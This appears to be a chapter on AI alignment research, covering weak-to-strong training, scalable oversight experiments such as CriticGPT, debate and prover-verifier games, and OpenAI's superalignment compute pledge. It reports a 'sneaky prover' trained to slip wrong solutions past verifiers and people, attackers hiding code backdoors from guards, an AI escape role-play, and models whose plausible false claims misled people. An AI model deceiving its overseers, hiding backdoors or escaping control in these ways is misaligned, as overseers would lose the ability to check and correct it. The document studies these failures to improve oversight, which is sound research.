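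Researchers trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths, science and graph puzzles, and replaced some correct answers with the wrong answer the model itself gave most often. With up to 30 per cent of the answers wrong, most models did about as well as with clean data. Qwen models kept improving at maths and science with as many as 70 per cent wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on the graph puzzles, got worse once half the answers were wrong.

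The tolerance of 70 per cent is less encouraging for weak human supervision than it sounds, because the experiment had no weak supervisor. The researchers used tempting wrong answers but assigned them to problems at random. A person's mistakes would be concentrated on the hardest problems, where a model has no correct labels to offset them.

It is also unclear how much the models learned from the rewards. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes did as well as correct ones. In their own experiments with clean rewards, training a maths-specialized Qwen model on just eight graph puzzles raised its score on a maths test by 21 percentage points. Eight puzzles can't teach that much maths, so most of the ability was probably there already and training brought it out, as with OpenAI's language tasks. The result is also some evidence that training on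 one kind of question can improve performance on another, although Llama models showed less of this effect.

Rahman and colleagues also tried training models without outside answers. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers worked only for the maths-specialized models. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved at science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 training steps as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers led to collapse in every setting. The confidence loss includes a similar term but keeps at least a quarter of the weight on the supervisor's labels, and these failures are a reason not to reduce that share to zero.

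The researchers found that the fragile models often reached right answers through reasoning that didn't support them. After more pretraining on maths and then training on worked solutions with full reasoning, Llama 3.2 3B improved under all three kinds of weak supervision they studied. Leaving out the reasoning removed most of the benefit. The researchers had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so the improvement under weak supervision depended on some strong supervision beforehand.

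### Using weak labels only when needed

Lang and colleagues applied a similar idea to the original experiment, using the supervisor's label only when the student was unlikely to know the answer. They first tested the student on other datasets with known answers, and trained a classifier to predict from a question whether the student would get it right. On the new task, if the classifier gave at least an 80 per cent chance that the student knew the answer, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

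The table gives the share of the performance gap that a Qwen-14B student recovered, in per cent.

| Task | Supervisor | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | GPT-2 | 46 | 61 | 65 |
| Reading (BoolQ) | GPT-2 | 4 | −11 | 15 |
| Common sense (CosmosQA) | GPT-2 | 21 | 27 | 35 |
| Science (SciQ) | Qwen-1.8B | 45 | 59 | 71 |
| Reading (BoolQ) | Qwen-1.8B | 18 | 33 | 41 |
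| Common sense (CosmosQA) | Qwen-1.8B | 21 | 21 | 45 |

Selective training did best in all six cases, though on BoolQ with the stronger supervisor another published loss function came within a point of it. Most of the gain came from the classifier. Without it, the last figure in the table falls from 45 to 21, the same as plain fine-tuning. These gains are evidence against EleutherAI's suggestion that plain fine-tuning already brings out nearly everything, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because selective training also uses correct answers from other datasets.

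The classifier therefore has to work on questions unlike those it learned from. Final accuracy on the science questions was between 89.8 and 90.7 per cent whichever of three datasets it was trained on. Lang and colleagues also report that it carried over from science to reading comprehension, common sense and maths, and from easier questions to harder ones. With a superhuman model, people would have to train the classifier on questions they could mark and rely on it for questions they couldn't. If it were wrongly confident on the questions people couldn't mark, the student would ignore its supervisor when it shouldn't.

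Another recent method improves the weak model's output instead. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) compares a small model before and after alignment training, then generates replies from the words that the training made more likely. Larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, learn from these replies. With 3-billion-parameter supervisors, they scored on average about 16.5 per cent higher than the untrained larger models on two tests of following instructions. Language models mark both tests, so the bias that Goel and colleagues found could affect the scores.

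### Whether anyone has removed the two disanalogies

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI said future work should fix the ways their set-up differed from people supervising superhuman models. One difference, which they called imitation saliency, remains. A superhuman model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what people would say, but none of these later experiments used a student that had been trained extensively to predict its supervisor.

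Later work makes the worry about copied mistakes more precise. Under the misfit theory, a student gains nothing if it can reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly and trains until it does. The results on shared mistakes suggest that the gain shrinks gradually as student and supervisor become more alike. Both are consistent with what OpenAI found when it made the supervisor easy to copy. A model that can predict people's mistakes might still not repeat them after training on human ratings. Developers could try to encourage this by stopping training early, but they would need some trustworthy answers to confirm that it had worked. EleutherAI likewise concluded that the method as a whole needs a check more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

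Researchers have partly removed pretraining leakage, the presence of human-written answers in the student's training data. In the molecular experiments, the student had learned from molecules rather than human writing, and it still beat its supervisors. People can't see how soluble a molecule is the way they can see what is in a photograph, so these experiments come closer to testing superhuman knowledge than OpenAI's image test did. However, the networks were small and predicted only a single number.

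Graph puzzles like those Rahman and colleagues used are rare in the text that models learn from, and Qwen models tolerated far fewer wrong answers in training on the puzzles than on maths. This would be expected if leakage had been making weak supervision look better than it is, although the puzzles may also have been harder in other ways. A cleaner test would use questions whose answers no one has written down but researchers can check, such as the result of a laboratory experiment carried out after the model's training ended.

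## Experiments in helping people judge work they cannot check alone

Research on scalable oversight tries to improve the supervisor, usually with AI help, whereas the weak-to-strong experiments left the supervisor as flawed as before. Researchers can test whether the help works only on questions where someone knows the right answers, although the method is meant for questions where nobody does.

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test whether people can supervise a model that is more capable than they are. Researchers choose a task on which the model outperforms ordinary people but not experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results only at the end. Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with plenty of debunked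 research and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training would have to get only sound advice from it. Everyone would be in a similar position with a superhuman system, except that here a doctor can tell people afterwards where they went wrong.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first sandwiching experiment, a simplified version, in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model. One set of questions, MMLU, came largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, was about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The model had the full story, but participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read it. The experiment used an answer key in place of experts, and participants could question the model but not retrain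 it.

| Percentage of answers correct | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66 | 67 |
| Person with model | 75 | 77 |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78 | 86 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately, clearing the conversation each time, which exposed inconsistencies. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

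The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. Each task originally had five participants, but the researchers excluded one from each group who scored higher alone than the model did. That makes sense in a sandwiching experiment, which needs people who lack some skill, but it also makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked, but people supervising a superhuman system would not have that feedback.

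The most worrying result is that access to the model raised participants' confidence on the exam questions more than their accuracy, by 26 percentage points compared with 18. The group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent on 84 of the 100 questions, but the group was right on only 81 per cent of those. It made about 16 mistakes, when that level of confidence implies about one. Participants sometimes believed the model's false claims because the claims sounded plausible and participants had little means of checking them.

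### Training a model to find bugs

Scalable oversight researchers on OpenAI's Superalignment team built a more specialized assistant called CriticGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) appeared in June 2024, the month after the team disbanded. It describes CriticGPT as a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a request and the code written in reply, then comments on any problems it finds.

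Human raters have trouble ranking such comments if they don't know what is wrong with the code, so the researchers planted the bugs.

1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, adds a subtle bug, and describes it as a reviewer would. The contractor also checks that an existing critic model misses the bug at least once in three tries.
2. The same contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, already knowing what a good one should mention.
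3. The researchers train the critic on these rankings with RLHF.
4. When the critic is in use, a search generates 28 candidate critiques and picks one by its reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage it comments on. A larger bonus produces longer critiques.

Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

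For comparison, contractors also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing their source. On planted bugs, the raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80 per cent of the time, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 per cent of the time. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs. But it may understate the model's advantage on difficult code, because a person had already caught all of ChatGPT's own mistakes used in the test.

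CriticGPT's main failing was reporting bugs that didn't exist. It made both false reports and trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training.

People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. But they were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, and their main contribution was to delete false claims. As code gets harder, people may become unable to tell which claims are false, and they would then contribute very little.

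The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed that there was a serious one in 24 per cent of cases. Without a critique, second raters found a serious problem in only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24 per cent covers only answers it had picked out. Even so, it shows that people had been approving answers with flaws they could recognize once the critic pointed them out.

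McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on ratings made with CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but said it might not, because a critic could remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. In the payments example, training amplified the consistent mistakes.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Another Superalignment group tried to make the work itself easier to follow, rather than give people a critic to help them judge it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given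 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

To prevent this, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. As the sneaky prover, it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

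The next round starts with a fresh verifier, which trains partly on the previous provers' solutions, including ones that fooled earlier verifiers.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. The prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge, although no person had taken part in the training. By the end, they were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training, and far more of them were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

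The sneaky prover improved too. Its mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, according to a pilot study that the researchers considered potentially flawed. The two provers are the same network with different instructions, so the training that makes its honest solutions clearer also makes it better at deceiving people when told to. The method also needs an answer key, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct.

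Training worked when the verifier had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen training settings, but suspected that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. Burns and colleagues had a similar concern about superhuman models that can predict human mistakes.

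### Debate between models that know more than the judge

Researchers outside OpenAI concentrated more on debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the most encouraging results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used difficult questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments, including any quotations from the story, which a program checked against the text.

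The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

| Percentage of judgments correct | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| Judge reads the story | 93 | 89 (from an earlier study) |

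Human judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and they were right on 94 per cent of those. By contrast, Bowman and colleagues' participants, who had only one model to talk to, were much too sure of their answers.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, for example by generating 16 arguments and choosing the one most likely to win. Model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This matters because RLHF also rewards a model for winning a judge's approval, usually without an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. It adds that many errors by human judges in consultancies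 occur because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring that evidence up.

The debates depended on the quotation checker. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. The judge also could have understood the text if given access to it, whereas a superhuman system would presumably know things that people don't and also reason in ways they couldn't follow.

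Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using nine tasks and four model judges. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. Debate helped every judge on these tasks except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving a judge the article worked better than debate, even for weak judges.

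Five tasks, on subjects such as maths, logic and science, gave judge and debaters the same information. The judge could simply answer the question, and debate added little:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate.

Kenton and colleagues considered the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Only one of the two middle judges improved with debate, and only modestly, which is not much support for the method. Debate also made no significant difference on the ninth task, which combined text with images.

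Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. In a more realistic comparison, the model chose which answer to defend, and it chose correctly 84 per cent of the time on the maths, logic and science tasks. Judges in a consultancy tended to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

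Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, which may have made debate look worse than it is. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people were more accurate than model judges with every method. A similar contrast appears in the title of a 2026 paper mentioned earlier, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Kenton and colleagues also only prompted their models to debate, while the theoretical case for debate applies to models that have trained against each other until neither can improve.

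### Weak critics for strong models

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the weaker party an easier job than solving the problem or deciding whether an answer is right. A small model comments on a larger model's answer, and the larger model revises it. The small model might only suggest that a condition is missing or that an extreme case needs checking, as people often do with chatbots.

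In one experiment, a model with 3.8 billion parameters commented on the answers of a model with 14 billion. The larger model's accuracy on a test of following instructions rose from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent. On hard science questions, it rose only from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent.

Some of the improvement on instructions may come from having a second try. The researchers also gave the larger model 16 attempts at each question and counted a success if any attempt was right. It succeeded on 77.8 per cent of the instruction questions without comments and 90.8 per cent with them. The researchers then reused a bad comment, where possible one that had led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the model still succeeded on 88.0 per cent. The quality of the comments mattered more on the science questions, where the model succeeded on 83.8 per cent without comments, 90.4 per cent with them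 and 83.3 per cent with bad ones.

Jin and colleagues also used the comments to train a model to give, without a critic, the answers it would have given with one. Average accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6 per cent to a peak of 68.7 per cent. In a separate experiment with smaller models, accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent after six passes through the training data. It fell to 39.3 per cent after ten, so developers would need questions they could mark to know when to stop training.

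They would also need correct answers to choose the comments. The researchers kept a comment only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. The weak critic suggested what to change, but the strong model learned only from suggestions that had passed a check against an answer key, which would not be available for work that nobody can mark.

### What happens as the gap widens

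Most of these experiments covered only a few combinations of judge and model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the two. They had models compete in four games, each with a guard and an attacker. In one, the attacker hid a backdoor in a program and the guard looked for it. Another was a debate, with the judge as the guard. The other two were Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer, and a role-play about an AI system trying to escape from a company.

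The researchers rated each model separately as guard and as attacker, using the Elo system from chess:

guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − guard's rating) ÷ 400))

A guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a guard rated 400 points lower has about a 9 per cent chance. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

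Greater general ability made models better judges of debates but hardly more successful debaters, which is a good sign for debate. In the backdoor game, ability helped attackers more than guards. More capable attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they were no better at hiding them.

From these trends, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the guard in general ability. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for backdoors and 9.4 for the escape game. Debate's figure is close to the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimates generally fell as the gap widened.

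The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers like the one in OpenAI's plan, in which each system, once checked, becomes the guard for a more capable one. All the checks must succeed, so adding steps helps only if each becomes much easier. Suppose a game favours neither side when the players are equally able, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. Crossing a gap of 400 points in one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24 per cent of the time, or about 6 per cent together, which is worse than the single step. If the guard instead has a 400-point advantage over an equally able attacker, crossing the same gap succeeds half the time in one step, about 58 per cent of the time in two, and 52 per cent in four. The chain therefore helps only in games that already favour the guard, and even then adding steps can lower the chance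 of success.

The exact estimates deserve little confidence. They assume that the trends continue in straight lines and that a model which passes one check can be fully trusted with the next. Among the models tested, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded 50 per cent success against the weakest guards in the backdoor game, so the estimate of 10 per cent seems to depend heavily on extending the trend lines. The attackers were also told to deceive in simple games, and their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of a system with its own reasons for deceiving people.

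The smaller experiments suggest that assistance helps when the capability gap is in a middle range, where the judge has something to gain from the stronger model and can still follow it. Debate did not help on reasoning tasks when the judge was as capable as the debaters, and the prover-verifier game failed when the two models were the same size. Both also failed when the weaker model was too weak. No experiment has established where a person supervising a superhuman system would fall relative to this range.

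In these experiments, assistance worked best when it led judges to something they could check directly, such as a quotation from a story or a faulty line of code. It worked less well when judges already had all the information but lacked the skill to reason about it. A flaw in code can also be hard to point to if it is spread across many lines, and McAleese and colleagues did not test CriticGPT on such bugs.

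## The pledge of 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute

Experiments like these need the same scarce chips that run ChatGPT and train its successors. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to set aside a fifth of its computing capacity for superalignment. Ten months later, people close to the Superalignment team told a reporter that it had received far less. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the promise is interpreted, and the amounts of computing capacity implied by different interpretations can differ by a factor of 40.

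### The wording

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement. It wrote in the opening summary that it was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" would go towards the problem of aligning superintelligence. It then called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

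The words "to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI owned or had under contract on 5 July 2023, so the pledge didn't grow when the company bought more. OpenAI did not disclose how much it had.

Many people took the pledge to be larger than it was. Wiblin told his listeners that 20 per cent of OpenAI's "computational resources" would go to the project. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, wrote that the company would give 20 per cent of its compute to the team itself. The South China Morning Post described the compute as what OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which confuses the date that fixes the amount with the period for using it. Leike also shortened the pledge, writing "20% of compute is not a small amount" in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

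He was more exact when he spoke to Filan that month. He said the pledge was for 20 per cent of the compute "secured so far", and that it would go to "this effort", which he immediately rephrased as the effort of aligning superintelligence. A year later, OpenAI's defence would depend on the difference between promising compute to a team and promising it for work on a problem.

### Counting a fifth over four years

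The period is harder to interpret than the amount. The pledge could mean 20 per cent of the compute spread over four years, or about 5 per cent a year. It could also mean that the team gets a fifth of the chips for all four years, which is four times as much. Chips can be reused, which fits the second reading, but OpenAI divided up time on them in a quarterly budget, as a company does with money.

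OpenAI doesn't seem to have told even the team how the 20 per cent would be calculated. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said there was never a clear way to calculate it. According to this person, the team didn't know whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

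An invented example shows how much these differ. It assumes that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and that its capacity triples every year. Capacity did later grow at roughly that rate. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reports that OpenAI told investors it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, triple the amount of the year before. In the example, the company would start the four years with 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The table shows how many units would go to superalignment, using each year's starting figure for the whole year.

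| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of July 2023 capacity throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 per cent of July 2023 capacity each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 per cent for three years, the rest in the last | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| A fifth of all OpenAI's capacity as it grows | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |

Reading the pledge as a share of OpenAI's growing capacity doesn't fit the words "to date", though the other three readings do. Leaving most of the compute for the final year would have suited OpenAI's plan, even if it sounds like a dodge. OpenAI meant to build an automated researcher first and then run very many copies of it, so it would have needed the most chips near the end.

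Growth also affects what a reported shortfall means. At this rate, OpenAI's capacity would have reached about 250 units after ten months, roughly how long the Superalignment team lasted. Five units are 5 per cent of the original 100 but only 2 per cent of 250. If the team was reported to have had 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, and this referred to the July 2023 capacity, it had 2 units, less than half of the 5 required under the 5 per cent reading. If the figure referred to the larger fleet, the team had all 5. Both amounts are below a constant fifth of the 2023 capacity, which would be 20 units, or 8 per cent of 250.

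### What Fortune's sources said

Kahn's article appeared in Fortune on 21 May 2024, days after Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. He cited half a dozen anonymous sources, who said they feared losing their jobs, or equity they had already earned, if they spoke openly.

All of them said that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The pledge used the same base, so later growth in OpenAI's compute can't explain the shortfall. If they are right, the team did not get the full 20 per cent from the start. But OpenAI could still have been providing 5 per cent a year, because that isn't close to 20 per cent either and Kahn gives no figure for what the team received.

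Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra capacity, known as flex compute, for projects that came up between the quarterly budget meetings. According to the sources, executives routinely rejected such requests from the Superalignment team. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. One source said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

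Every research team at OpenAI presumably wanted more chips than it got, so a refused request is weak evidence by itself. These refusals are stronger evidence because the team was supposed to have a large reserved share and was apparently far below it. Executives might also have refused requests in the first year because they planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth. But they could then have told the team about the plan, and Kahn's sources don't mention them doing so.

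Leike had made part of the complaint under his own name. In the posts explaining why he had left, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months, but he gave no figures.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five of them said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour, and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One source disputed this, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if an existing shortage got worse. But if the team was short from the beginning, the fight over Altman can't be the main reason, and OpenAI may never have included the pledge in its compute budget.

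### OpenAI's answer to the senators

Two months after the Fortune article, Brian Schatz and four other US senators sent Altman a US Senate letter (2024), dated 22 July, asking whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to devote 20 per cent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. They asked him to describe the steps the company was taking if it did, or to give the actual percentage if it did not.

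The senators cited both the announcement and Kahn's article, but they asked about a looser promise than the one OpenAI had made. They left out the date that fixed the amount of compute, and they referred to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment. They also asked OpenAI for a percentage only if its answer was no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to US lawmakers on 31 July that the company would keep its promise, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reported. He wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just in one team. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had used for this work so far. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Altman similarly described a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

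Wiblin and Shapira had understood the pledge very differently a year earlier, but Kwon was partly right about its wording. OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and had said that many teams would contribute, so the Superalignment team's share alone can't prove a breach. Proving one would require adding up the compute that every team at OpenAI used on the problem.

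That concession is of limited help to OpenAI. Suppose the Superalignment team had 2 of the 100 units and OpenAI was obliged to devote 20 to superintelligence alignment. Other teams would have had to use the remaining 18 on it, nine times as much as the team that OpenAI called its chief bet. Nobody who has spoken about the pledge, on either side, has identified work on that scale.

Kwon also broadened the purpose of the pledge beyond its original wording. OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and in the same announcement it had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models. Safety "across the company", in Kwon's phrase, covers both. A filter that stops ChatGPT from helping with a scam could count towards his version of the pledge, and so could RLHF, one of the techniques that OpenAI had said would not scale to superintelligence.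 OpenAI has to do a good deal of such work anyway to sell its products, and without a definition of safety work it might reach 20 per cent just by counting what it already did.

Altman's version was even looser. He didn't mention capacity secured by July 2023, so a literal reader could think he was promising a fifth of all the compute OpenAI had or would later have. Kwon's letter still tied the pledge to what the company had secured a year before. Altman was probably just abbreviating the pledge, as Leike had done in 2023, but a senator could reasonably have wanted to know at the time which of the two promises OpenAI thought it had made.

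### The New Yorker's figures

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a number for the team's share in a New Yorker investigation in April 2026. They mainly examined whether people who had worked with Altman trusted him, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported, and the compute pledge was one of many episodes they described. Mowshowitz quotes their account of the pledge in *OpenAI #16*.

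According to that account, Altman had considered endowing a prize before he settled on an in-house team in the spring of 2023. Farrow and Marantz estimated that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. By comparison, OpenAI later offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman systems. Four people who had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it said the team actually had between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. One researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

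Farrow and Marantz did not name any of these people. Some of the four may also have talked to Kahn in 2024, so the two reports may not be independent. The claim about old chips comes from one person and covers most of the team's compute, though Tech Brew wrote in its summary of the investigation as if the claim covered all of the compute.

The 1 to 2 per cent figure is also undated. If it refers to OpenAI's capacity in July 2023, the team had at most two-fifths of what the 5 per cent reading required. If it refers to capacity as it grew, the result depends on the growth rate, which OpenAI hasn't published for those months. At the tripling rate used above, capacity would have averaged about 164 units over the team's ten months. One to two per cent of that is between 1.6 and 3.3 units, still short of 5, although 2 per cent would have been enough in the last weeks, when capacity was about 250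 units. Computing capacity may have grown faster than this, because gigawatts measure electricity and newer chips do more computing with the same power. The team probably received less than even the 5 per cent reading required, but that conclusion rests on a borrowed growth rate and an anonymous estimate.

Old chips could make the shortfall worse. If the team had 2 of every 100 chips, and each did a third as much work as a newer one, the team would have had about 0.7 per cent of the computing power. If the sources had already allowed for the difference in speed, their figures need no correction. Giving the team old chips would not necessarily have broken the pledge, because OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which would be old hardware by 2027 in any case. But a fair fifth would have included some of the best chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 as well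 as the worst.

Researchers on the team believed that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI disputes this but not the figure of 1 to 2 per cent.

Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. They paraphrase her without saying who described the conversation. If the report is accurate, it is more damaging than the percentage, because an executive who expected OpenAI to supply most of the compute in the fourth year would have told Leike to wait. Her answer would also be hard to reconcile with Kwon's assurance to the senators, a few months later, that OpenAI was still keeping the commitment. Murati may have meant only that the team could not have a fifth of the chips immediately, but the word "never" suggests otherwise.

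Leike, unlike the other team members, spoke on the record. "It was a pretty effective retention tool," he told Farrow and Marantz. He seems to have meant that the team, or the compute promised to it, persuaded people to stay at OpenAI who might otherwise have left. A sincere promise could have had the same effect, and he did not say that the company made the promise to retain staff. Mowshowitz was less cautious, putting the passage under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake" and describing the promise as both valuable and massively broken. The evidence that OpenAI broke the promise is much better than the evidence for "always fake", which is a claim about what the company intended in July 2023.

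### What OpenAI could still show

On the evidence so far, the Superalignment team never had a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 capacity. Kahn's sources all said this, and Kwon and Altman did not contradict them in saying that the pledge covered the whole company. People still dispute when the shortage began and whether OpenAI kept its best chips for commercial work. Outsiders do not know whether the company has given the promised amount to the problem as a whole, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any accounting of the pledge.

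In August 2026 OpenAI gave a separate figure of 20 per cent, for the extra compute needed for its new safety monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. For every 100 units of compute used to run a monitored model, the monitoring uses roughly 20 more, though the amount varies a lot with the kind of work. Detectors that need little compute examine the model's internal activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI systems. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that OpenAI was not claiming to spend 20 per cent of its chips or budget on alignment.

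Monitoring would still count as safety work under Kwon's description of the pledge, and could satisfy that version almost by itself. If OpenAI's capacity was 100 units in July 2023 and tripled each year, it was 900 units two years later. To monitor models that used only a ninth of that capacity, OpenAI would need 20 units, as much as the fifth of its compute it promised in 2023. None of those units would need to go to research on aligning a superintelligence.

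The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep the pledge as written, and growth has made the pledged compute a much smaller share of its total. On the same assumption, 20 units are a little over 2 per cent of the company's capacity in mid-2025. Using them for one year would supply the full amount under the 5 per cent reading. Using 80 units, about 9 per cent of capacity, for one year would supply the equivalent of a fifth of the 2023 capacity for all four years. But that compute would arrive more than two years after OpenAI disbanded the team it had announced alongside the pledge.

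## The end of the Superalignment team

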